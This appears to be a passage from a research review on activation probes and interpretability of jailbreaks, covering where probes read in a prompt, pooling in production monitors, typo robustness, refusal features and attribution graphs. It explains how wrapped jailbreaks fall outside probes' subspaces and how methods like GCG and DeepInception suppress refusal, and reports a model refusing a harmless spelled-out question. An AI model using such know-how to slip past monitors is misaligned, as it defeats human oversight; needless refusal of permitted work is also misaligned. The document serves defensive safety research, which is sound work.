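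Researchers can also remove verbal cues from the data before they train a probe. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) started with 161,430 harmful prompts and repeatedly kept the half that were hardest for a word-frequency classifier to distinguish from harmless ones. This makes vocabulary much less useful as a cue, but it may also favour prompts with doubtful labels, since a harmless prompt labelled harmful by mistake would also be hard to distinguish.

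Matched pairs give tighter control over the influence of individual words. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) describes a probe for moral content, trained on pairs that share a morally loaded verb and differ only in context. A classifier based on single words scored only 0.63 on these pairs. The paper also lists three standard checks: leaving out every pair that contains a certain word, such as "betray"; testing on paraphrases; and swapping the words that a probe might be relying on. For harmful requests, the swaps should go both ways, with harmless requests put in the form of harmful ones and vice versa.

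Researchers should test a probe on datasets it was not trained on, and should hold out closely related datasets together. Reporting both the AUC and the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate would show whether a probe fails because it ranks examples poorly or because its threshold is wrong.

Even a probe that passes all these tests shows only that the hidden states contain information about harm. To show that the model uses this information, a researcher has to change the hidden states along the probe's direction and compare the effect on the model's answers with the effect of equally large changes in random directions.

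## Where in the prompt a probe should read

At each layer, a model produces one hidden state per token, so a 200-token prompt has 200 hidden states. Most of the probes described so far read only one of these, at or near the end of the prompt. The last position draws on the whole prompt, but evidence of harm from earlier tokens may not persist there in a form that a simple probe can detect. The evidence that a simple probe can detect differs even between the last instruction token and the last template token.

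### The same requests, plain and wrapped

In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) measured how much a probe at the last position misses. The probes follow the design of SafeSwitch, a safety system in which a probe checks the prompt and switches on a refusal module if it detects harm. Their training data contained only plain harmful and harmless prompts. Doda tested the probes on new harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, first on their own and then inside jailbreak templates. The last column shows false alarms on XSTest's harmless prompts.

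| Model | Plain requests caught | Wrapped requests caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 95% | 87% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 72% | 23% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 95% | 64% | 36% |

The probes also caught at least 96% of the plain requests in AdvBench and HarmBench, so unfamiliar requests alone can't explain the drop. Lowering the threshold would catch more of the wrapped requests, but it would also flag even more harmless prompts.

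A SafeSwitch probe first reduces the hidden state to 64 weighted sums and bases its decision on these. Doda increased the number to 1,024 to test whether 64 was too few. Detection of wrapped requests rose from 72% to 78% in Llama, hardly changed in Mistral and fell from 64% to 56% in OLMo. The lack of a consistent improvement is unsurprising if the final decision is also a weighted sum, because the probe then amounts to a single direction, however many sums it computes first.

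### Probe-visible energy

Doda then asked how much of the difference between missed jailbreaks and harmless prompts could affect the probe at all. The 64 weighted sums depend only on the part of the hidden state that lies in a subspace of at most 64 dimensions. Moving the hidden state at right angles to this subspace changes none of them. If Πd is the projection of a direction d onto the subspace, the probe-visible energy of d is

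E(d) = |Πd|² / |d|²

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers and the probe uses only the first. A shift of (3, 1) has a probe-visible energy of 9/10, or 90%. A shift of (1, 7) is more than twice as long, but its probe-visible energy is 1/50, or 2%.

The energy was 3.5% in Llama, 2.4% in Mistral and 3.2% in OLMo for the direction from the average harmless prompt to the average missed jailbreak, compared with between 9% and 13% for the direction from harmless to plain harmful prompts. Missed jailbreaks therefore differ from harmless prompts mainly in ways that don't affect the probe.

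As a baseline for these percentages, a random direction in 4,096 dimensions would have an average of 64/4,096, or 1.6%, of its energy in the probe's 64-dimensional subspace. Even the difference that the probe learned to detect lies mostly outside that subspace. Part of the contrast also comes from how the prompts were selected. Missed jailbreaks are by definition those with low probe scores, so they are likely to differ little from harmless prompts along the probe's directions. Much of the difference outside the subspace may come from the templates' length and style rather than from harm.

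### High scores earlier in the prompt

Doda applied the probes unchanged to every token to test whether they could detect the request earlier in the prompt. Matching tokens located the original request in 35% to 55% of the missed jailbreaks, depending on the model. In all of these, the probe's score was above the threshold of 0.5 somewhere within the request and below it at the end of the prompt. In Llama, the highest score within the request averaged 0.998, and the final score averaged 0.174. The other missed jailbreaks may behave differently, since they did not contain the request's tokens in their original order.

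Using the highest score anywhere in the prompt flagged every jailbreak, but it also flagged every XSTest prompt. In Llama, the highest score in these harmless prompts also averaged 0.998, so a high score within a harmful request is much weaker evidence of detection than it seems.

One likely reason is that the probes were trained only on last-position hidden states, so their scores at other positions have no clear meaning. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found a similar problem with truthfulness and sentiment. In all three of their models, the score at the last token separated the two classes better than the maximum score over all tokens.

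### Following the whole path

Doda also built a detector that uses the path as a whole. It reduces each token's hidden state to 64 principal components and fits two hidden Markov models, one to plain harmful prompts and one to harmless prompts. A hidden Markov model treats a sequence as switching between a few unobserved modes (two in this case), each of which produces points around its own average. Given a new path, each model calculates how probable that path is, and the detector compares the results:

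s = [log p_harmful(path) − log p_harmless(path)] / T

Here T is the number of tokens. If a path of 100 tokens has a log-probability of −5,000 under the harmful model and −5,200 under the harmless one, the score is 2. Dividing by T keeps small differences at each token from adding up to a large score in a long prompt.

The detector caught 90% to 95% of the jailbreaks that the last-token probes had missed, although its training data and the prompts used to set its threshold contained no jailbreaks. It flagged 6% to 15% of the XSTest prompts, fewer than the probes did. The 64 principal components captured 12% to 34% of the energy in the difference between missed jailbreaks and harmless prompts, more than the probes' subspace did.

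However, Doda did not test harmless requests in the same jailbreak templates. A detector that flagged every elaborate role-play would do equally well on this test, because the XSTest prompts are short and direct. Longer XSTest prompts also tended to score higher, with rank correlations of 0.30 to 0.48. Doda presents the trajectory model as a way to diagnose the probes' failures, not as a finished detector.

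### Pooling scores over tokens

A simpler way to use the whole prompt is to train a pooling probe, which combines information from many tokens into a single score. Suppose a linear probe scores each token in two prompts. The first contains a harmful request of three tokens and has the scores 0, 0, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0, 0. The second is harmless but contains an alarming word, and has the scores 0, 0, 0, 5, 0, 0, 0, 0.

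| Pooling method | Harmful request | Alarming word |
|---|---|---|
| Last token only | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Maximum | 4 | 5 |
| Highest mean of three neighbouring tokens | 4 | 1.7 |

The last token's score does not distinguish the prompts, and the maximum score ranks them in the wrong order. The mean works here, but if the same request were in a 1,000-token prompt whose other scores were all zero, the mean over the whole prompt would be 0.012. The highest rolling mean over three neighbouring tokens would still be 4.

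An attention probe learns how much each token should count. With h_j as the hidden state at token j, it computes

score = Σ w_j (v · h_j), where w_j = exp(q · h_j) / Σ_k exp(q · h_k)

The vector v gives each token a score and the vector q determines its weight.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of combining token scores into one decision in Llama 3.3 70B. The probes looked for conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice, which is a broader target than harmful intent. The last-token probe consistently performed badly. Attention, the mean and an average weighted by the scores themselves worked best.

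Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, found the opposite for the mean. In GPT-4o, averaging the hidden states of all tokens, after scaling each to the same length, worked much worse than using only the last token's hidden state. They tested different properties, including harassment, violence and factual errors, so the best method seems to depend on the model and on what the probe detects.

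Pooling also fails to fix some of the earlier weaknesses. McKenzie and colleagues' attention probe flagged a harmless question about a food delivery because the question mentioned an emergency exit. It also sometimes gave a high-stakes request a lower score when the rest of the prompt was harmless.

### What production monitors read

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes Google DeepMind work that informed the probes now used in Gemini. The paper's probes are trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks from every token's hidden state at one middle layer. Training on prompts of up to a million tokens cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, so the researchers looked for a pooling method that would work on long prompts after training only on short ones.

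| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Known jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 70.5% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0% | 2.4% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Rolling attention | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.4% |

MultiMax computes several different scores at each token, takes the maximum of each over the prompt and adds the maxima. Rolling attention computes an attention-weighted mean in every window of ten tokens and uses the highest of these means. As in the invented example, averaging over a very long prompt almost erased the signal from a short attack, while taking the maximum detected the attack but raised more false alarms.

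Anthropic's monitor also covers the reply. It applies a linear probe to the hidden states from all layers at every token as the model writes (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++*). In training, the researchers averaged the scores over 16 consecutive tokens so that a single high score would not flag a whole conversation. During a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal.

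With a second classifier, the probe can raise many false alarms without causing harmless requests to be refused. McKenzie and colleagues recommend the same arrangement, because their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a threshold that flagged 1% of the others. The best language model they tested as a classifier caught 55%, but it used about a million times as much compute as a probe.

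Averaging over windows still leaves some false alarms. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, attribute them to training methods that give most weight to a few high-scoring passages, such as technical terms in a harmless discussion of biology. Their probe instead averages the eight highest-scoring windows, so several parts of the conversation have to support the decision. They also add a penalty for isolated high scores in harmless conversations. Together, the two changes raised detection at a 1% false-alarm rate by about 36% over strong earlier methods.

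Attackers can optimise prompts against all of these detectors. Kramár and colleagues report that their own techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks adapted to them.

### How typing mistakes affect a probe

Where a probe reads also determines how much a typo affects it. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) replaced single letters with their neighbours on the keyboard and compared the hidden states with and without the typo. At the token with the typo, the hidden state rotated by 43 to 56 degrees on average in three models. For comparison, the hidden states at the end of two different prompts in Llama 3.1 8B were typically about 35 degrees apart. Ten tokens after the typo, less than 15% of the rotation remained.

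Mistakes near the end of a message therefore disrupt a last-token probe the most. The researchers trained such a probe on prompts from 29 datasets, then added an average of 3.3 small errors to each test prompt, mostly close to the end. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the detection rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, although the AUC fell only from 0.998 to 0.9925. The errors rarely changed how the models interpreted the prompts. In a separate check that also included much heavier errors, a judge model rated the intent as preserved in 95% of cases.

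Replacing the linear probe with an MLP at the same position did not help, so the problem was the position, not the type of probe. Probes that pooled over the whole prompt lost at most half a percentage point. The pooling method mattered once every second word contained a typo. Detection then fell by about 4 points with attention or MultiMax, by 7 points with the last-token probe, and by 17 points with an MLP probe that averaged over all tokens.

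David and colleagues also found a way to make probes that read a single position less sensitive to typos. They added about 30 tokens of fixed text after the user's message and trained the probe on the hidden state at the end of that text, where the effect of a typo has mostly faded. Detection was then 99.3% without typos and 98.7% with them. The service discards the added text before the model replies, so the answer does not change.

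### Adding a classification instruction

If a service adds text anyway, its wording might make the probe more accurate. Tillman and Mossing had found that asking GPT-4o a question about the category of interest, such as whether a passage contains violence, made probes more accurate, especially when they had little training data. David and Fomin tested which part of such an instruction matters by comparing their classification request with other texts of similar length. They trained a new linear probe for each text. The table shows the change in average AUC, in percentage points, compared with no added text, on datasets not used in training.

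| Added text | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| Read the message carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Classify it by length | −1.6 | +1.2 | +3.1 |
| Classify it by grammar | +2.0 | +0.9 | +2.3 |
| Classify it as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| Classify it as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

The meaningless labels A and B did about as well as the real ones, but the criterion still mattered in Llama, where classifying by grammar helped and classifying by length did not. The averages also combine datasets with very different results. In Llama, telling the model to read carefully raised the AUC from 80% to 89% on one set of prompt injections and lowered it from 83% to 63% on another.

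The real labels had a clearer advantage at a strict threshold that allowed 1% false alarms. They raised Llama's average detection rate by about 20 points, while A and B lowered it by 8. In Gemma, the real labels raised it by 24 points and A and B raised it by 18. Meaningless labels can therefore rank prompts as well as real ones but still make a worse detector when few false alarms are allowed.

Pooling and the added instruction partly complement each other. In Llama, adding the instruction raised the average AUC of the last-token probe from 89.8% to 93.6% and that of an attention probe from 92.8% to 95.3%.

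All three researchers behind the typo study, including David and Fomin, work for Zenity, which sells security products for AI agents. This gives them a commercial interest in detectors like this one, so independent tests would be useful.

### Whether regions depend on the task

David and Fomin's measurements in Gemma bear on whether malicious prompts have a fixed region. For each source of attacks, they calculated a direction as the difference in means between malicious and harmless prompts. The average cosine similarity between the directions for different sources was 0.18 at the end of the user's message and 0.90 after a classification instruction. The second figure is far above the 0.5 or so that a shared set of harmless prompts can produce by itself.

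The directions also became more useful for detecting new attacks. A direction calculated from all but one source separated the remaining source's attacks from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.74 without added text and about 0.93 with it. In Llama and Qwen, the AUC was already 0.93 and 0.96 without added text, which may explain why the instruction did less to align their directions.

The added text cannot have changed the representations of the user's own tokens, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. It adds later positions, and at the last of these, malicious prompts from different sources differ from harmless ones in nearly the same way. The region a prompt falls in therefore depends on the prompt, the token position being read, and any text between them.

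How much the task matters is less clear. In Gemma, the AUC for new sources rose to about 0.93 with any added text, including the unrelated fact, so most of that improvement may come from reading at a later position. Two other results suggest that the task has some effect. Llama's probe improved with most of the classification instructions but not with neutral text, and the real labels improved detection at a strict threshold.

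Where a probe reads may also have affected earlier tests of whether jailbreaks share a direction. Kirch and colleagues' probes, which mostly failed on new types of attack, read only the last token of the prompt. Repeating their test with probes that read after a short text added to the prompt would show how much of that failure came from the position rather than the attacks.

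## What features and circuits show about jailbreak prompts

Two jailbreak prompts can produce hidden states at the same position for different reasons. The model may not have worked out what one request was about, but may have done so for the other while another part of the prompt cancelled the signal for refusal. Both prompts could score the same along a direction and belong to the same cluster, so to tell them apart, researchers have to examine what each layer added to the hidden state and what caused it.

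### Reading a middle layer as words

The logit lens scores possible next words from the hidden state of an earlier layer, using the matrix that the model normally applies to the last layer. Suppose that hidden states have two numbers and that the matrix has the row (2, 0) for "Sure" and (0, 3) for "Sorry". If the hidden state is (2, 1) after layer 10, "Sure" scores 4 and "Sorry" scores 3. If it is (2, 3) after layer 20, "Sure" still scores 4 but "Sorry" scores 9, so "Sorry" now leads.

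The same multiplication shows how much each attention head and MLP contributed to a word's score. A head that added (0, 2) between these layers raised the score for "Sorry" by 6. In early layers, the lens mostly produces meaningless words.

He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakLens*, combined the lens with probes to study seven jailbreak methods in five Llama and Vicuna chat models. They trained the probes on AdvBench requests and harmless versions of them, such as a question about protecting personal information instead of stealing it. In Llama 2 7B, the probes distinguished the two sets with nearly 99% accuracy from about layer 10. The lens translated the direction between the centres of the two sets into "Sure" at one end and "Sorry" at the other, which suggests that the direction reflected the coming reply as well as the harm in the request.

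From about layer 18, harmless prompts decoded to words of agreement, and harmful prompts without a jailbreak decoded to words of refusal. Among the jailbreaks, an example of DeepInception, which places the request inside nested fiction, produced no refusal words at any of the layers shown. A GCG example produced both agreement and refusal words, with "Sure" ahead in the last few layers. A PAIR example produced only refusal words.

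To find the components that produce these words, the researchers subtracted each head's contribution to "Sure" from its contribution to "Sorry". One head in layer 21 contributed most to refusal, and one in layer 26 contributed most to compliance. The table shows their activity in Llama 2 7B, scaled so that the refusal head's activity is 1 for plain harmful prompts and the compliance head's is 1 for harmless ones.

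| Prompt | Refusal head | Compliance head |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| Harmless | −0.08 | 1.00 |
| GCG (optimised suffix) | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| PAIR (rewording) | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| AutoDAN (evolved fluent prompt) | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| CodeChameleon (code completion) | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| ReNeLLM (rewording inside a task) | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| GPTFuzz (mutated templates) | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 0.10 | 1.00 |

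Jailbreak methods varied in their effects when He et al. measured them. GCG and PAIR left the refusal head at full strength, while AutoDAN and GPTFuzz hardly activated the compliance head. The paper nevertheless concludes that every method suppresses refusal and strengthens compliance.

The method also favours late components because it measures only what a head adds directly to a word's score. It therefore misses the indirect effect of an early head that activates the refusal head. A head's contribution also does not show what the model would do without that head.

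Across jailbreak prompts, the activity of the two heads correlated at 0.64 to 0.79 with a probe's harmlessness score for the prompt. Part of this correlation follows from the setup, because the researchers chose the two words from the probe's direction, and the heads add their output to the hidden states that later layers pass on.

The probe scored some prompts as less harmless than the heads' activity would predict. The model typically started its reply to these prompts by refusing, then answered anyway. A measurement at the end of the prompt can therefore correctly predict the first words of a reply but miss the harmful answer that follows.

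*NeuroBreak* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a single refusal score per component is too coarse, and presents a visual tool for analysing individual MLP neurons. An MLP's output is a sum of fixed vectors, one per neuron, each multiplied by that neuron's current activity. The tool therefore classifies each neuron by both its general tendency towards or away from harm and its contribution on a particular prompt. Users can then disable the neuron to test its effect.

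### Splitting a hidden state into features

The logit lens can only express a hidden state in vocabulary words, and "this request is dangerous" is not a word. A sparse autoencoder instead rebuilds each hidden state x from its own dictionary of features:

f = φ(W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The list f gives the activity of each feature, and the function φ sets most of its entries to zero. The matrix W_d contains the features' directions, and x̂ is the rebuilt version of the hidden state x. Training reduces both the error between x and x̂ and the amount of activity in f.

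Suppose the dictionary contains the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The hidden state (3, 4) can be written as 3 times the first feature plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. Training penalises total activity, so it favours the third feature, which gives a total of 5 instead of 7. Researchers then label the feature by reading the texts on which it is most active.

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, used such features to test whether a model's representation of harm drives its refusal. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, they took the ten features in each layer closest to the averaged refusal direction, then kept the 20 across all layers with the largest estimated effect on the reply's first word. They did this for each of seven categories of harm. They used the name "refusal features" for the few that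 appeared in every category and "harm features" for the rest.

They then multiplied the activity of the harm features by −3 and measured the refusal features at the end of the chat template. The refusal features' activity fell by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Doing the same to a random set of features, 100 times as large as the harm set, lowered it by only 5% and 19%. This is causal evidence that harm features help activate refusal features. The angle between two directions could not show which one influences the other.

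The researchers next compared disguised harmful requests with plain versions of the same requests. The table shows how much less active the features were in the disguised versions.

| Disguised request | Gemma: refusal features | Gemma: harm features | Llama: refusal features | Llama: harm features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model answered | 73% | 49% | 40% | 10% |
| Model refused | 18% | 30% | 10% | 5% |

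The drop in refusal feature activity is unsurprising, since the researchers selected these features for their effect on refusal. The harm features are more informative. In Llama, they were almost as active in successful jailbreaks as in plain requests, another case in which the model represents harmfulness but doesn't refuse. In Gemma, their activity fell by half, mostly at the final template tokens.

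In another experiment, the researchers added a suffix to harmful requests one token at a time. In a Gemma example, one word that presented the request as fiction sharply lowered the refusal features. Reversing the harm features after that word had little further effect, which suggests that the word and the harm features influence refusal through the same path.

Yeo and colleagues also trained two classifiers on plain prompts, one using full hidden states and one using only refusal features. They counted a classifier as correct if it grouped successful jailbreaks with harmless prompts, because the model had answered both. In Llama, the refusal-feature classifier did this for 66% of the jailbreaks and the hidden-state classifier for 3%. The hidden-state classifier labelled the other 97% harmful, which a developer who wants to catch jailbreaks would prefer, but this could reflect a bias towards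 the harmful label, since a random baseline labelled 99% of them harmful.

### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

An average over many jailbreaks may describe none of them well. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, instead look for the smallest set of changes that makes a model refuse one particular jailbreak. Their method, LOCA, compares the jailbreak with the plain request, which the model refuses:

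1. It pairs each token of the jailbreak with a token of the plain request, repeating or skipping tokens where the lengths differ.
2. For every token and every sparse-autoencoder feature, it estimates how much the reply's first-word probabilities would move towards those for the plain request if that feature's direction took its value from the plain request.
3. It makes the most effective change, recalculates the estimates and repeats, up to 20 times.

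The estimate in the second step for a feature with direction v is

(slope of the mismatch along v) × (h_plain − h_jailbreak) · v

where the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of first-word probabilities. A slope of −0.2 and a difference of 3, for instance, predict that the mismatch will fall by 0.6.

In Llama 3.1 8B, an average of six to eight changes in an early layer was enough to restore the original first word. Gemma 3 27B needed about nine, and these worked only from layer 36 onwards. Two earlier methods, including one adapted from Yeo and colleagues, usually failed even after 20 changes. In Llama, the effective changes were mostly at the user's tokens in early layers and shifted towards punctuation and the chat template in the middle layers. This fits the finding that, at the end of the template, prompts group by whether the model refuses them.

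For an AutoDAN prompt that tells Llama to act in a privileged mode, two changes in layer 11 were enough to make the model refuse. One strengthened a feature that is active on harmful requests, and the other weakened a feature that is active on harmless requests for code. The explanation in layer 3 took five changes and was harder to interpret. The last change strengthened a feature for harmless questions, which should have made refusal less likely. Kumar and Ahuja think they probably misunderstood that feature.

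These results show that a few changes are enough to restore refusal, but not that the changed features caused the jailbreak to succeed. The search chooses among thousands of features at every token and optimizes directly for the refusal's first word, so it might also restore refusal with a few changes using a dictionary of random directions. Running it on such a dictionary would be a useful control.

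### Tracing which features feed which

Identifying features at two layers does not show how the earlier features led to the later ones, because an MLP layer mixes its input through very many neurons. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored transcoders as a way round this problem. A transcoder learns to imitate what an MLP does to its input, using features that are rarely active, whereas a sparse autoencoder rebuilds a hidden state. Researchers can then substitute the transcoder for the MLP and follow the connections between features. *Circuit Tracing*, Anthropic's methods paper, calls a model with this substitution a replacement model.

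For one prompt, the influence of feature s on a later feature t is

A(s → t) = a_s × w(s → t)

as *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) writes it. Here a_s is the activity of s, and w is the amount by which t's input changes for each unit of s. If s has an activity of 4 and w is 0.5, s contributes 2 to t. Drawing all the large contributions gives an attribution graph.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku with a transcoder of 30 million features. When the model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones in the original model, the answer became "Sacramento".

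### A jailbreak that the model refused late

Lindsey and colleagues also traced a jailbreak that hides the name of a weapon in a word puzzle. When a user asks for instructions directly, features for the weapon combine with the word "make" to activate features for making it. These activate features for harmful requests, which lead to a refusal. With the puzzle, the model named the weapon, began to give instructions and refused only in its second sentence. The graphs and interventions suggest this sequence:

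1. At the end of the prompt, separate features promoted different letters of the answer, and nothing combined them into the concept of the weapon. Two features related to harmful requests were at only about 2% of their level for the direct request.
2. After the model had written the weapon's name, features for the weapon were active but those for making it were not. When the researchers artificially activated one of the latter, features for harmful requests became active and the model could refuse at once. Features for the weapon in general did not have this effect.
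3. The model then restated the request in its own words. The features for making the weapon rose to about 80% of their level for the direct request, but the chance of an immediate refusal was only about 5%. The model mostly continued the sentence it had begun.
4. At the start of the next sentence, features for a new sentence combined with those for harmful requests, and the model refused.

This gives a concrete reason why a model might represent a jailbreak prompt far from plain harmful requests. At the end of the prompt, the model had not yet computed what the request was about, so a probe there would have had little sign of harm to detect. A probe that also read the reply would have had more to detect. However, the evidence comes from one partly successful jailbreak of one model, and a role-play template that leaves the request in plain words must work differently.

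The last step is the least certain. When the researchers set the new-sentence features to zero, the model refused directly if they held its attention weights fixed, but continued to comply if they let the weights change. The main cause therefore seems to act through attention, which the graphs do not explain.

### A refusal that the graph could not explain

In *Circuits Updates*, Chen and Lindsey (2025) describe a similar prompt that spells out the weapon's name in separate letters. The same model refused it. Chen and Lindsey had expected this prompt to fall between the successful jailbreak and the direct request, but in its graph the features for making the weapon did not contribute to the refusal.

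The graph implied that the model would also refuse a request about detecting the weapon instead of making it. The model did refuse this harmless version, although it answered the same question in normal spelling. The graph did not show the cause of the refusal, because most of the input to the features for harmful requests came from error nodes, which represent the part of the computation that the transcoder fails to reproduce. Chen and Lindsey suggest that the spelling resembles jailbreaks from the model's training, but they found no direct evidence for this.

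The pair of prompts is a small version of the comparison between harmful and harmless requests in the same disguise. The unusual form alone produced a refusal, so it made the model treat a harmless request as more harmful.

### Automatic analysis in 2026

Researchers read and label these graphs by hand, so they can study only a few prompts. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates this work. It groups features by what activates them and what they affect, and a language model writes and scores a description of each group. In Llama 3.1 8B, it found groups responsible for a jailbreak that elicits harmful advice, and the researchers could use those groups to steer the model.

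*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) counts patterns in the graphs. Graphs of successful attacks had on average 67.5 more forks, where one feature feeds two others, and fewer chains, where one feature feeds a second, which feeds a third. The paper concludes that jailbreaks create parallel paths around a sequence of safety checks. But a long prompt can add forks by adding features, so the comparison needs harmless prompts of the same length.

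The paper also describes its measure of how far a jailbreak's graph deviates from normal as 18 times more stable than an older one, but most of this apparent advantage comes from the smaller scale of the new measure's numbers. In a test on ten pairs of prompts, the new measure had an average of 0.217 and a standard deviation of 0.073, while the old one had an average of 3.995 and a standard deviation of 1.834. The standard deviation is therefore 34% of the average for the new measure and 46% for the old one.

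### How much the methods explain

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from these successes. Even in those cases, the graphs covered only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have since replicated and extended the method.

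A replacement model can also produce the right output through different steps from the original model's. If feature A activates B and B activates C, a transcoder that spans several layers may learn to connect A directly to C, and training it to use few features may encourage this. The graph would then omit the step through B. Interventions on the original model help to detect such errors, but they sometimes need to be unnaturally strong. In the weapon example, the researchers activated the feature at ten times the level it reached later.

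Feature labels can also cause errors. Chen and Lindsey found that a feature whose example texts were all about bombs also responded to user names and computer code containing the word "bomb".

### Whether features agree with averaged directions

An autoencoder trained again from a different random start may learn different features. *Circuits Updates* cites a comparison by Sun and colleagues of features that are active on a large share of tokens. Across training runs, these features spanned the same subspaces, but their individual directions often differed. For example, one run might learn the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another might learn (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). Both pairs span the same plane, but they have no direction in common.

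It is unclear whether this also applies to the rarer features for harm and refusal. Yeo and colleagues used different dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B from those Kumar and Ahuja used, so a practical test would be to apply both methods with both dictionaries.

If features agree with an averaged direction, that is good evidence only if the researchers found the features without using the direction. Yeo and colleagues used the direction to find theirs, and they acknowledge that this may have excluded other relevant features. Kumar and Ahuja did not use the averaged direction in their search, yet in the AutoDAN example they found a feature for harmful requests at the end of the template, about where researchers locate refusal using averages.

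Lindsey and colleagues also looked at individual features rather than starting from an averaged direction. In graphs for 200 harmful prompts, they found several dozen features that consistently influenced refusal and formed several loose groups. They think this fits a cone of refusal directions better than a single direction. Features for particular dangers also fed into more general features for harmful requests. Yeo and colleagues found the same order in two other models.
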